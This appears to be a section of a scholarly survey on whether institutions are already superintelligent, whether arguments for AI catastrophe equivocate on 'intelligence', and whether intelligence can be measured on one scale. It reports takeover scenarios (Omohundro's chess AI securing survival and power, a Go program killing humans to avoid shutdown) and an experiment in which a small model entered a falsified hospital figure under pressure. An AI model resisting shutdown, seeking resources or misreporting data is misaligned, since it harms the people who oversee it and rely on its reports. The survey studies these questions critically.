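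Narayanan and Kapoor have begun turning their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into a system that would warn when agents cross capability thresholds relevant to large effects in particular fields. This could make the later steps easier to test. They consider crossing such thresholds necessary for those effects but not always sufficient. If agents crossed them and little happened, that would support the view that institutions limit AI's power, while large effects soon afterward would count against it.

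## The case that corporations, markets and states are already intelligent

Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to limit what intelligent machines can do. Other writers argue that institutions are themselves a kind of superhuman intelligence, and that people have lived among them for centuries. Some mean that markets and bureaucracies handle more information than any person could. Others mean that companies and states have beliefs and goals of their own, which is a much stronger claim. A few use the comparison to argue against forecasts of superintelligent machines.

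### Prices, forms and polls

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945), a classic economics essay, starts from the fact that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among people who each understand their own circumstances, such as a shipper who knows which steamers are sailing half empty. A central planner couldn't gather it all, partly because statistics lump together things whose differences matter locally. Hayek argues that prices let people coordinate without sharing what they know.

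Hayek's example is tin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three manufacturers each buy 100 tonnes a month at $30,000 a tonne. A can maker would switch to aluminum if the price rose above $32,000, a solder maker would keep buying up to $50,000, and a maker of pewter tankards would keep buying up to $80,000. Then a mine floods, and the monthly supply falls from 300 tonnes to 200. The buyers bid up the price until it passes $32,000, when the can maker switches and leaves the remaining tin to the other two. None of them has to know about the mine. They would have done the same if the mine had stayed open and a new industry had bought 100 tonnes a month, and Hayek thinks it very significant that the cause makes no difference.

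The price works because it leaves out almost everything, including some things that may be important. It would be the same if the cans were for famine relief and the tankards for collectors. It reflects only how much each buyer is prepared to pay, which depends on wealth as well as need.

In *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, extends this idea to government offices and computers. He argues that markets, government offices and computers all process more information than people do, and do it faster and more accurately. They do this by reducing the world to narrow inputs: prices in a market, entries on a form in a government office, bits in a computer. They then find patterns in these inputs without knowing what causes them. Danzig compares this to the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who spent years fitting shapes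 to the orbits of the planets and found that they were ellipses, but couldn't say why, which Isaac Newton explained two-thirds of a century later.

Danzig calls markets "purely correlative", which seems too strong. A trader who buys wheat because a drought will ruin the harvest is reasoning about causes, and that purchase raises the price. The market itself has no theory of droughts, but it depends on people who have one. Danzig also wrote that only humans have insight into causes. That was a common view in discussions of machine learning in 2022, but it is hard to maintain now that AI systems routinely work out why a program is failing and fix it.

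Danzig more or less admits that his standard for intelligence is loose. He says people tend to call a system intelligent when it takes in information and produces something more valuable by a process they can't see into. If they understand the process completely, they call it "just computation". By this standard, a market would become less intelligent whenever economists got better at explaining it. The looseness does little harm to Danzig's purpose, which is to suggest how people might control machines, because his advice could be good even if no bureaucracy is intelligent. Governments keep checking officials through probation, supervision and audits, and he thinks machines whose abilities change will need something similar.

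The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi make the most developed version of this comparison. It began with Shalizi's blog post *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010). "The Singularity" is a name for a future moment when technology transforms human life beyond prediction. Shalizi argues that it has already happened, that we call it the industrial revolution, and that it was over by the end of 1918. It produced vast, inhuman systems for processing information, namely the market system and modern bureaucracy. Farrell and Shalizi (2023), in *Behold the AI shoggoth*, an article for *The Economist*, describe these systems as much older cousins of language models. (A shoggoth is a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, and a popular joke among AI researchers depicts a chatbot as one wearing a mask.)

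Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, adds democracy to the list. Opinion polls reduce what millions of people think to a few percentages, and Farrell doubts that people have coherent views on many of the subjects pollsters ask about. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he and Shalizi call all these simplifications "coarse-grainings". A coarse-graining keeps a few features of something complicated and discards the rest, and the choice of what to discard usually helps some people at the expense of others.

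One example is the wheat trade in nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants sorted wheat into broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The grades made a national market possible, but they also let the owners of grain elevators mix a little good wheat into poor wheat until the mixture just qualified for a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how, because the system looked purely technical. The harm was much worse in Maoist China, where provincial statistics exaggerated the harvest. The central government took crops based on those figures, and over 30 million people starved.

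Writers who say that superintelligence is already here sometimes cite this work, but Farrell and Shalizi don't share that view. Farrell writes that none of these systems is "actually intelligent", or able to make choices on its own behalf. Shalizi refers to the systems' "drive" to expand because "purpose" would be too human a word. They claim that something can operate on a superhuman scale, and crush people, without wanting anything.

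They think language models also lack intentions, but the comparison with markets is weaker here. Markets lack intentions because of how they work, and a machine could compress information as markets do and still have intentions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they point out that although engineers use optimizers to adjust a model during training, the finished model isn't an optimizer. That is a fair distinction, but an optimizing process can produce something that pursues goals, as natural selection did when it produced animals. Whether training does this depends on how training works, which the comparison with markets doesn't show.

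### Companies as agents

The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers attributes goals to institutions in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures* (Kuipers, 2012). He starts from a leading AI textbook's definition of an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A thermostat arguably meets that definition, so Kuipers also requires an intelligent agent to represent knowledge and draw inferences from it. A corporation keeps its knowledge in databases, memos and the heads of its employees. It draws inferences through its business procedures, or when its members check one person's proposal against the company's goals.

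Kuipers's best evidence that a large company is distinct from the people in it is that Apple fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. He accepts that some managers at Apple outmaneuvered another, but he thinks such contests are also how the company decides, much as competing signals between neurons are part of how a brain decides. The case proves less than he suggests, because Apple could be distinct from Jobs without being anything more than its remaining managers.

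The philosopher Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), gives a better argument. He sets three conditions for being an intentional agent:

- It has states that represent how things are, which function as beliefs.
- It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which function as desires or goals.
- It can act on its environment in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

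List thinks people are justified in attributing such states to a group when they can't explain its behavior otherwise, which is the same kind of reason physicists have for believing in gravity. Scholars of international relations, for example, explain the Cold War by treating the United States and the Soviet Union as strategic players. Nobody explains anything by treating the pedestrians on a street as a single agent. Workers on strike aren't a single agent either, according to List, because the individual workers are still the agents, even though they act together.

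This still leaves the suspicion that a company's beliefs are just its managers' beliefs under another name. List's reply draws on formal results showing that a group can't always form consistent judgments by taking a majority vote on every question. Suppose that a company will build a factory only if demand will grow, costs will stay low and the city will grant a permit. Its three directors disagree:

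| | Demand will grow | Costs will stay low | City will grant permit | Build the factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Director 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Director 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

A majority accepts each of the three conditions, but every director thinks the company shouldn't build the factory. If the company votes on each condition and then applies its rule, it will build the factory anyway. Three people in a room would probably notice the conflict. But a large company might leave demand to one department, costs to another and permits to a third, and could then act on a judgment that no member holds.

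A typical large company meets List's conditions fairly easily. Its accounts and sales forecasts represent how things are, and its targets represent how it would like them to be. When the two differ, it hires people, cuts prices or files lawsuits. If one route to a target is blocked, it usually tries another. Most states qualify in the same way, because they have official estimates, policies, and civil servants and soldiers who carry out those policies.

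A market is different because it has no preferences of its own. The price of tin might pass as a kind of belief, since it reflects how scarce tin is, but nothing in the market represents how scarce tin *ought* to be. The only preferences belong to the participants, such as miners who want a high price and manufacturers who want a low one. Economists say that under ideal conditions a market maximizes the total gains from trade, but we don't need to suppose that this is its goal, just as we don't need to suppose that a soap film minimizes its surface area on purpose.

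Suppose that after the flood the government caps the price of tin at $30,000, so that the three manufacturers want 300 tonnes and can get only 200. Some sellers may break the law for a higher price, and the can maker may lobby to keep the cap. These people are pursuing their own goals, and their goals explain what happens. There is no need to add that the market as a whole is trying to get around the cap. (The firm that runs a metals exchange may well be an agent, but that firm isn't the market.)

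A company can be an agent in List's sense without being very intelligent. He says that animals and robots can also meet the conditions, and that agents vary enormously in sophistication. But he thinks group agents are special cases of AI systems, with people in place of electronic hardware. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023) instead calls corporations hybrid agents, because they are human organizations. The human role matters for forecasts because a company can't act unless some of its members do, and they can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist, whereas an AI system may not need such cooperation.

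Kuipers isn't very reassured by the fact that companies are made up of people. Companies have no fixed lifespan, so they can benefit from compound interest for centuries, and competition eliminates those that fail to protect their wealth. He thinks they lack a conscience because they aren't conscious and can't feel guilt or shame. He sees a danger that they will subjugate humans rather than drive them extinct, and he compares this to the position of chickens and dairy cows. He doesn't think this is inevitable, because the law allows companies to consider more than profit.

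He also considers the risk of a robot takeover "very small", but he barely argues for this, and one of his own examples gives a reason to doubt it. He imagines a company, perhaps in finance, that has automated all its work and has no human employees or even shareholders. If companies are already agents that compete for wealth without a conscience, replacing their human members with machines would remove the members who do have a conscience.

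### Chiang and the fears of Silicon Valley

Ted Chiang's BuzzFeed essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) uses companies to cast doubt on the forecasts. In a passage that MetaFilter's *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017) quotes, Chiang writes that superintelligence is "such a poorly defined notion" that one could imagine it taking almost any form, such as a benevolent genie or a mathematician that proves theorems too abstract for people to understand. But when Silicon Valley imagines superintelligence, the result is "no-holds-barred capitalism". His example is Elon Musk's hypothetical AI, which is built to pick strawberries and covers the planet with strawberry fields. He thinks it behaves like a technology company that cares only about market share.

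Chiang is right that the definitions alone don't determine what a superintelligence would be like. But Bostrom argues separately that most goals would give a superintelligence a reason to seek resources. Even Chiang's mathematician could prove more theorems with more computers. To show that the forms are equally plausible, Chiang would have to answer this argument rather than describe the people who believe it.

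Scott Alexander makes a similar complaint in the Slate Star Codex post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agrees that companies and superintelligent machines are alike, because both optimize for a goal and disregard other human values, but he thinks this makes the machines more believable. He points out that stars work like fusion power plants, and nobody concludes from this that fusion power plants are impossible. He also objects that the fear of such machines began with philosophers and scientists, and that Silicon Valley capitalists took it up later. In 1951 Turing spoke of machines taking control, which supports this point.

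Chiang's other objection is that the strawberry picker lacks insight. Most adults have at some time questioned whether what they were doing was a good idea, and Chiang thinks a superintelligent machine should be able to do the same. Like Lawrence's objection to a machine with one crude goal, this assumes that intelligence includes choosing sensible goals. A machine whose only goal was strawberries could carefully consider what it was doing and carry on. Chiang's own comparison with corporations shows how this can happen. Slate Star Codex notes that the people at Facebook know that users value friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

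Chiang finds it ironic that people worry about giving AI good goals when they have failed to teach companies ethics. This is a reasonable complaint about priorities, but if centuries of law haven't reliably made companies serve the public, that is a reason to expect trouble with machines too. His essay may be better read as a warning about capitalism than as a case against AI risk. He later said that most fears of technology are "best understood as fears or anxiety about how capitalism will use technology", according to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. He has argued separately that an intelligence explosion is implausible, for reasons that don't depend on any likeness between AI and companies.

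### Markets that predict and steer

Neil Chilson, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Reason, draws the opposite lesson from capitalism. He argues that markets meet the book's definition of intelligence because prices predict scarcity and steer resources to the uses people value most. Markets also grew without a designer, and nobody fully understands or controls them, which Yudkowsky and Soares find alarming in AI. Yet markets have brought unprecedented prosperity and no existential catastrophe.

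This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a powerful system must be dangerous if nobody understands it. As an objection to the definition, it works only if markets steer in the sense that Yudkowsky and Soares intend, which is toward a destination. A market has no destination apart from those of its buyers and sellers. At a stretch, one could say that it steers toward the greatest total gain from trade. It would then have some intelligence by their definition, but so does a chess program. Their forecast is about machines that predict and steer far better than people across nearly every domain, and a market's good record at allocating tin is weak evidence about such machines.

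The record also comes from markets made up of people and constrained by laws. Danzig observes that governments have repeatedly intervened in response to how markets work, often after something went wrong. A machine might be able to do without humanity, but a market can't while humans do the buying and selling.

Chilson also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the definition of intelligence. An AI that tried to steer civilization would have to deal with markets, societies and ecosystems that react to what it does, and he thinks no machine, however intelligent, could predict those reactions efficiently. That would make detailed central planning difficult. It is less clear that markets would restrain the AI, because anyone who can pay can use them. In Hayek's example, manufacturers can respond to a tin shortage without knowing its cause, so they wouldn't need to know that an AI was buying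 the tin.

### Conclusions that don't add up to one

These arguments can't all count against superintelligence forecasts. If Farrell and Shalizi are right about markets and bureaucracies, a system can process information on a superhuman scale without having any goals. That is a problem for forecasters who infer goals from capability alone, but it doesn't show that machines trained to complete tasks will lack goals. If List and Kuipers are right about companies, people have already created artificial agents with goals of their own and found them hard to govern. That would be a precedent for one of the forecasts' stranger premises. Chiang and Chilson disagree about whether capitalism is a danger or a reason for reassurance.

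These arguments, even combined, don't show that superintelligent agents already exist and that humanity has survived them. The most clearly superhuman examples are markets, which aren't agents. The clearest agents are companies and states, and Bostrom, for one, denies that any of them performs well enough across different fields to be superintelligent. The combined argument therefore works only if "intelligence" means large-scale information processing for markets and the pursuit of goals for companies. Lawrence accuses Bostrom of the same kind of switch between meanings.

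## Does the argument for catastrophe use one meaning of intelligence throughout?

An argument equivocates when a word changes meaning partway through and a step depends on the meaning staying the same. Other changes in meaning are harmless. For example, strong things can lift heavy weights, and this coffee is strong, but it doesn't follow that this coffee can lift heavy weights. Each premise is true in some sense of "strong", but no single sense makes both true. Some critics say that the argument from superintelligence to catastrophe fails in the same way. To answer them, a defender has to find one sense of "intelligence" in which every premise is plausible.

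### Fodor's three senses

In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, James Fodor (2018) finds three senses of the word in Bostrom's book and cites the pages where each appears. He numbers them, but names are easier to remember:

- **Breadth:** the ability to perform most or all of the mental tasks that humans can perform.
- **Quantity:** a single measurable amount of general mental effectiveness, something like IQ.
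- **Planning:** skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means.

Fodor then considers four things that he thinks Bostrom's argument requires, and judges how likely each would be if intelligence had that meaning:

| What the argument requires | Breadth | Quantity | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fast rise far above human level | very unlikely | likely | unclear |
| All six superpowers | very likely | very unlikely | very unlikely |
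| An absurd final goal, such as maximizing paperclips | very unlikely | unclear | likely |
| Goals that stay the same | unlikely | unclear | likely |

He admits that these judgments are vague and subjective. What matters to him is that no column makes all four outcomes likely.

The top row comes from a dilemma about self-improvement. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would be better than people at building AI because building AI is a mental task. This argument relies on intelligence being broad. But his equation for exponential growth requires a single number that grows at a rate proportional to its size, and a mixture of many abilities doesn't provide one. If intelligence is instead a single number like IQ, a machine could score very high and still be useless at building AI.

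Fodor also doubts that skill at planning would make a machine good at language, scientific research and manipulating people. This is the least convincing part of the table. The planning sense of intelligence covers prediction in general, and a machine that couldn't predict what people would say or do would be bad at predicting a large part of the world. The planning sense, if it is general enough, therefore includes much of the breadth sense.

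The rows about goals raise a harder problem. A machine with human breadth could ponder moral dilemmas, interpret poetry and examine its own desires. Fodor finds it "extraordinarily unlikely" that it would remain convinced that only paperclips were worth pursuing. Commenters under the essay replied that some famous intellectuals have had terrible moral views, and that some sociopaths are good at most things people do. Fodor answered that a broadly capable machine might well end up with goals opposed to human values, but not with extremely narrow ones. This is a large concession, because a machine with rich, well-considered goals that left no room for people would be as dangerous as one that wanted paperclips.

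### Müller and Cannon's version

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a similar charge in formal terms. They reconstruct the usual argument in three steps:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses a risk of human extinction.

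They think that both premises are true, but in different senses of "intelligence". Step 1 requires general intelligence, meaning the human range of abilities at a much higher level, because a machine with less than that wouldn't escape control. Step 2, the orthogonality thesis, requires only instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given goal. With the senses made explicit, the argument becomes:

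1. A machine with superhuman *general* intelligence is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of *instrumental* intelligence can go with any goal.
3. Therefore, a machine that humans can't control could have any goal, including one that leads to extinction.

Step 3 no longer follows. It would follow if any level of general intelligence could go with any goal, but step 2 doesn't claim that. General intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, but its other parts may limit which goals it can go with. For example, someone skilled at the wheel can drive anywhere, but a good bus driver also has to follow the route.

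Müller and Cannon think general intelligence restricts an agent's goals, because people have general intelligence and reflect on their goals. When two goals conflict, a person has to decide which matters more, sometimes on ethical grounds. Somebody brought up to count grains of sand could come to see this as pointless and stop. An intellect that greatly exceeded human performance should be able to do the same.

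They also argue that a machine without this ability wouldn't be dangerous. Programs already play Go far better than any human, and they threaten nobody because they consider only the board. In a scenario from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, a computer whose goal is to maximize its chess performance works out that it needs to survive and to secure more computing power and a reliable supply of electricity. To work this out, it has to stop treating the chessboard as the whole problem, which Müller and Cannon call stepping out of the frame. They contrast a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war.

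Müller and Cannon then imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of an existing Go program. Supposedly it could work out that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, yet it couldn't arrive at the thought that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find this limit arbitrary, and ask why a machine that can recognize what is relevant wouldn't recognize the relevance of reflecting on its goal.

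Their examples of frames don't quite support this. A general who gives up a battle is still trying to win the war, and an adult who lets a child win at chess cares more about the child's enjoyment than about the game. Both sacrifice one aim for another they already have, and a machine could do that constantly without questioning its final goal. Even the example of the sand counter is doubtful, because that person may have counted sand only to please the family.

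### Reflecting on a goal without changing it

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that both premises need to use the same sense of intelligence, but thinks the instrumental sense is enough for both. He can't think of any mental ability that wouldn't serve some goal, and he sees no reason to make an exception for moral reasoning.

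Häggström accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, since people can, though he isn't sure how often it would. But it would need a standard for comparing goals. A machine whose goal is to maximize paperclips might consider protecting ecosystems instead. It would still have the old goal while deciding, so it would choose whichever option leads to more paperclips. In most situations, that means keeping the old goal.

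Bostrom also describes an exception. A more powerful AI captures the paperclip machine and threatens to destroy it and any paperclips it finds, unless the machine adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. If the machine obeys, its captor will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The machine rewrites its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips. In his milder examples, an agent might make promise-keeping a final goal so that others would trust it, or drop part of a complicated goal to save storage.

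*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) uses similar cases to distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis. The strong version holds that nearly any level of intelligence is compatible with nearly any goal in every environment, and the cases are counterexamples to it. They don't refute the weak version, which requires only that some suitable environment exist for each combination. But a machine that changes its goal because of a threat or a bargain isn't doing so because of a moral insight.

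On the thoughts that seem closed to AlphaGo+++, Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. Greater intelligence can make a false conclusion harder to reach. A cleverer agent, for example, is less likely to decide that the Moon is made of green cheese. He suggests that to a machine that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so the claim that killing all humans has negative utility would be false, other things being equal. He adds that if the phrase instead refers to pleasure and suffering, the machine could agree that killing everybody would have negative utility and do it anyway, because it cares about neither.

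Müller and Cannon asked readers of the forum LessWrong to look for mistakes in their paper, and much of the discussion concerned the same distinction. Müller and Cannon took the orthogonality thesis to mean that a machine can't even consider whether a world with more pleasure is better than one with more pain. A reader answered that agents can consider any claim without being motivated by it. The reader was right, because the thesis is about final goals and doesn't limit what a machine can think about. Another reader added that a paperclip maximizer could write a philosophy essay if the essay would lead to more paperclips.

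A third reader offered AIXI, the theoretical agent that maximizes reward, as an example of a superintelligence that never revises its goal. The reply was that AIXI can't reason about goals, and Müller and Cannon had already noted that it can't revise its reward function. But AIXI could produce excellent reasoning about goals if somebody rewarded it for doing so. Whether it "can reason about goals" therefore depends on whether intelligence means good performance or a particular way of thinking.

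The authors accepted one correction, that their first premise might be stronger than necessary. It states that a superintelligence *would* be out of control, whereas most people who worry about this say only that it *could* be.

### One sense for both premises

The replies suggest a way to repair the argument. Suppose that a superintelligence is a machine that can greatly outperform people at virtually any mental task whenever doing so serves its goals. The argument is then:

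1. Such a machine is a realistic prospect, and humans might not be able to control it.
2. Such a machine could have almost any final goal.
3. Therefore, a machine that humans can't control could have a goal that leads to extinction.

Step 3 now follows, and "superintelligence" has the same meaning throughout. The definition includes Fodor's breadth, because its tasks include manipulation and moral reasoning, and it includes planning, because the machine performs these tasks in pursuit of a goal. One commenter on Fodor's essay imagined a paperclip maximizer that answers moral dilemmas by simulating several clever humans at high speed. Fodor replied that the simulated people would be separate agents, who might not share the machine's goals. This is a fair objection to the example, but a machine may be able to predict what a good philosopher would write without containing a simulated person.

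The dispute is now about step 2. A defender of the argument has to hold that a machine could reason about ethics as well as any philosopher and not act on its conclusions. Müller and Cannon consider this possibility but say it needs a substantial justification, and they ask whether a superintelligence without motivation would be dangerous at all. Here they confuse moral motivation with motivation in general, since a machine with no moral motivation could still be strongly motivated to win at Go.

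According to Häggström, step 2 fails only if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them makes the agent act on them. He calls this the Moral Realism Tall Order. He doubts that it is true, but admits that it would defeat most of his reasoning about paperclips. He also admits that this reasoning is partly circular, since it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. Even if the Tall Order were true, people might not be safe. If morality requires maximizing pleasure, a moral machine might replace human brains with something that produces more pleasure per kilogram.

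The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, examines the link between judgment and action more closely. Strong moral internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right must have some motivation to do it. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65 percent of metaethics specialists accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and about 41 percent did the same for internalism. If these opinions were unrelated, about 27 percent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so the real figure is probably lower.

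Dung argues that a superintelligence might behave badly even if strong internalism were true. Internalists usually accept that a professor of moral philosophy could write excellent papers but feel no inclination to behave morally. They deny, however, that such a professor is making genuine moral judgments. They can describe a machine that calls killing wrong and then kills everybody as likewise making no genuine moral judgment. Dung finds that description "not comforting." Müller and Cannon attribute to Kant the stronger view that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and more motivation to follow it, and Dung's reply doesn't refute that view.

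The repaired argument therefore has to define superintelligence by performance. If genuine moral judgment were required, an insincere machine wouldn't count as a superintelligence, however dangerous it was. It also becomes harder for Bostrom to say that a superintelligence might lack the moral beliefs that would motivate it. If humans can comprehend self-motivating moral truths, a machine that couldn't would be worse than humans at something important. The forum post *the domain of orthogonality* argues that such truths would rule out a large part of Bostrom's graph of goals and intelligence.

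The defense also assumes that the machine would keep its goal. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that an agent can be skilled at choosing means without doing so. Once an agent abandons a goal, it no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. This seems correct, but it shows only that abandoning a goal isn't a mistake in reasoning about means. An agent can still have a reason to keep its goal. A mother offered a pill that would end all her concern for her children has a reason to refuse it now, even though she wouldn't regret taking it afterward. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to study agents with randomly selected desires and finds a bias toward preserving those desires. This bias doesn't guarantee that a machine would keep its goal, but a dangerous machine would have to keep it only long enough to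 act on it.

A change in the machine's goal would make people safer only if the new goal were better for them. Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with picturing this as a goal moving through a space of possible goals until it reaches a resting point. Most goals are possible resting points if the orthogonality thesis is true, but only one is if the Tall Order is true. There could also be several, some good for people and others not. Müller and Cannon said they assumed only that the results of reflection wouldn't be random, which is compatible with several resting points.

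### Evidence from present systems

Experiments show that a language model can make good moral judgments and still behave badly, though they can't settle what a superintelligence would do. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) asked small models what a person in a given situation should do, and also gave them instructions that put them in that person's place. In one situation, a hospital worker named Dana has to record an average emergency-room wait of 38 minutes, when a figure below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that Dana should enter the true figure, but in Dana's place it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

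In 19 percent of the scenarios selected because the model's choices were mixed or contradicted its judgment, the model usually took the action it had judged wrong. That fell to 10 percent when Reblitz-Richardson removed the pressure. Part of the difference between judging and acting came from the format, since the model could reason before judging but had to act immediately. Three of the five models tested showed no detectable effect of pressure. Two of the five started from the same Llama model, and only the one that Meta had trained further showed the effect, so the later training must have made the difference.

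These results favor the repaired argument, because they suggest that moral knowledge alone doesn't determine what a model does. They also give Müller and Cannon some support, since both models that showed the effect acted more in line with their own judgment when they reasoned about the stakes first. But reasoning also moved some models toward following a written rule when the rule harmed someone who wasn't present. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models that score well on tests of moral judgment can still act destructively as agents when their goals conflict or they come under social pressure.

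Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that shape how a model responds. In some runs the models had to decide for themselves what a "better" version would be, and in others they had no assigned goal. Across 54 runs, honesty, clarity and curiosity kept recurring in the prompts, and these values remained even in a run with 101 rounds of revision. This is weak evidence that values survive reflection, because the experiment measured the content of the prompts, not the models' behavior. Developers had also already trained the models to be good assistants, so the experiment couldn't show whether reflection would correct a bad goal.

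*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that intelligence can't be separated from values because perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish. This is plausible for animals, but developers choose what to reward when they train a machine. Dung points out that they can train a system to excel at earning nearly any reward, however pointless. Some game-playing programs, for example, have learned to collect points by moving in circles indefinitely.

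Dung leaves open whether developers could use any reward they liked to teach an AI the full range of real-world abilities. He quotes the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other. If so, a superintelligence with terrible goals would be possible but unlikely. The argument's second premise would still be true, but the danger would be much smaller. To show that catastrophe is likely, a forecaster has to show that developers would find it hard to give a superintelligence safe goals, and they can't show this by defining intelligence.

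### The speed of improvement

The repaired argument also leaves out how fast machines would improve. A commenter on Fodor's essay applied Good's argument to each ability separately, reasoning that a machine better than people at every mental task would also be better at improving every ability. This version supports feedback without treating intelligence as a single quantity. Fodor accepted that such a machine would be a better designer, but pointed out that being good at something may have little to do with being good at improving it. Playing chess well, for instance, may not help anyone write a better chess program. The size of each gain could therefore be almost anything.

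Another commenter noted that several abilities could reinforce one another and still produce runaway growth. Suppose two abilities start at 1, and each improves by a tenth of the other's level per unit of time. Both grow exponentially, rising about a thousandfold in 69 units. If each instead improves by a tenth of the *square root* of the other's level, both rise only about 20-fold in the same time. Fodor agreed that abilities could reinforce one another, but said that Bostrom hadn't argued that they do and that they might also hold one another back. Thorstad makes the same complaint about Bostrom's defense of fast growth as about Chalmers's.

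The table below gives the sense of intelligence that each step toward catastrophe needs, and what a forecaster must add to it.

| Step | Sense it needs | What a forecaster must add |
|---|---|---|
| Machines surpass people | performance at most mental tasks | evidence that people can build such machines |
| Machines build better machines | performance at AI research | evidence that better designs are within reach |
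| Improvement is fast | a quantity whose growth feeds back on itself | evidence of how much each gain helps the next |
| Machines escape control | performance at tasks such as hacking and persuasion | evidence that this would overcome organized resistance |
| Machines could have harmful goals | performance, or skill in choosing means | the assumption that good moral reasoning need not control action |
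| Machines keep those goals | skill in choosing means | the assumption that they judge new goals by their present ones |

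## Can intelligence be measured on a single scale?

A forecaster who predicts that machines will improve quickly needs a quantity that increases, and one who predicts explosive improvement also needs units to measure it. AI systems have clearly become better at many things, but it is less clear that these gains are increases in a single thing called intelligence, or that anyone could tell a doubling of it from a 10 percent rise.

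### Squirrels, chess and the word "general"

Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, argues that people wrongly picture intelligence as a single level, like loudness, that rises from mouse to human and could keep rising. He compares this to the old idea that evolution is a ladder with humans at the top, though every living species has been evolving for equally long. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human can do. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

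That conclusion is too strong, because a mind that does better at every task on a list ranks higher however the tasks are weighted, as with Legg and Hutter's environments. The comparison therefore doesn't need a single scale. The squirrel example shows only that the list has to leave some tasks out, as Bostrom does with "virtually all domains of interest."

Kelly's objection does make such clean victories look unlikely, because the more dimensions there are, the harder it is to win on all of them. If results on ten tests were unrelated, and each test was like a coin toss between two people, one of them would win all ten in only 1 pair out of 512. But suppose every two tests had a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that one score fixes the other. If scores followed a bell curve, one person would then win all ten in 2 pairs out of 11. How often minds can be ranked without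 a scale therefore depends on how strongly their abilities are correlated, which researchers can measure.

Kelly also argues that no design can be best at everything, because engineers always face trade-offs. Two hundred years after the industrial revolution, machines as a class run faster, lift more and cut more precisely than people, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. This is a reasonable precedent for AI, though a single language model already writes programs, translates and proves theorems, a much wider range of tasks than any lathe could do.

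The computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yann LeCun goes further than Kelly and denies that general intelligence exists. In December 2025, the news site The Decoder reported that LeCun had called the concept "complete BS" on a podcast. He said that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence only appears general. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

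LeCun and three colleagues then made the argument at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They say that evolution made people good at what survival required and left them blind to how much else there is. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history. Programs that are not especially hard to write play far better than he does, so LeCun and his colleagues think he is good at chess only by human standards.

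Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every computable environment. They argue that a brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

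Hassabis is describing what a brain could do without limits, while LeCun is describing what it does within them, so both can be right. Neither view is much of an obstacle to forecasts of superintelligence. If people are narrow specialists, machines have more room to surpass them, as in chess. The paper proposes that the field aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do. A system that had finished learning all this would come close to superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

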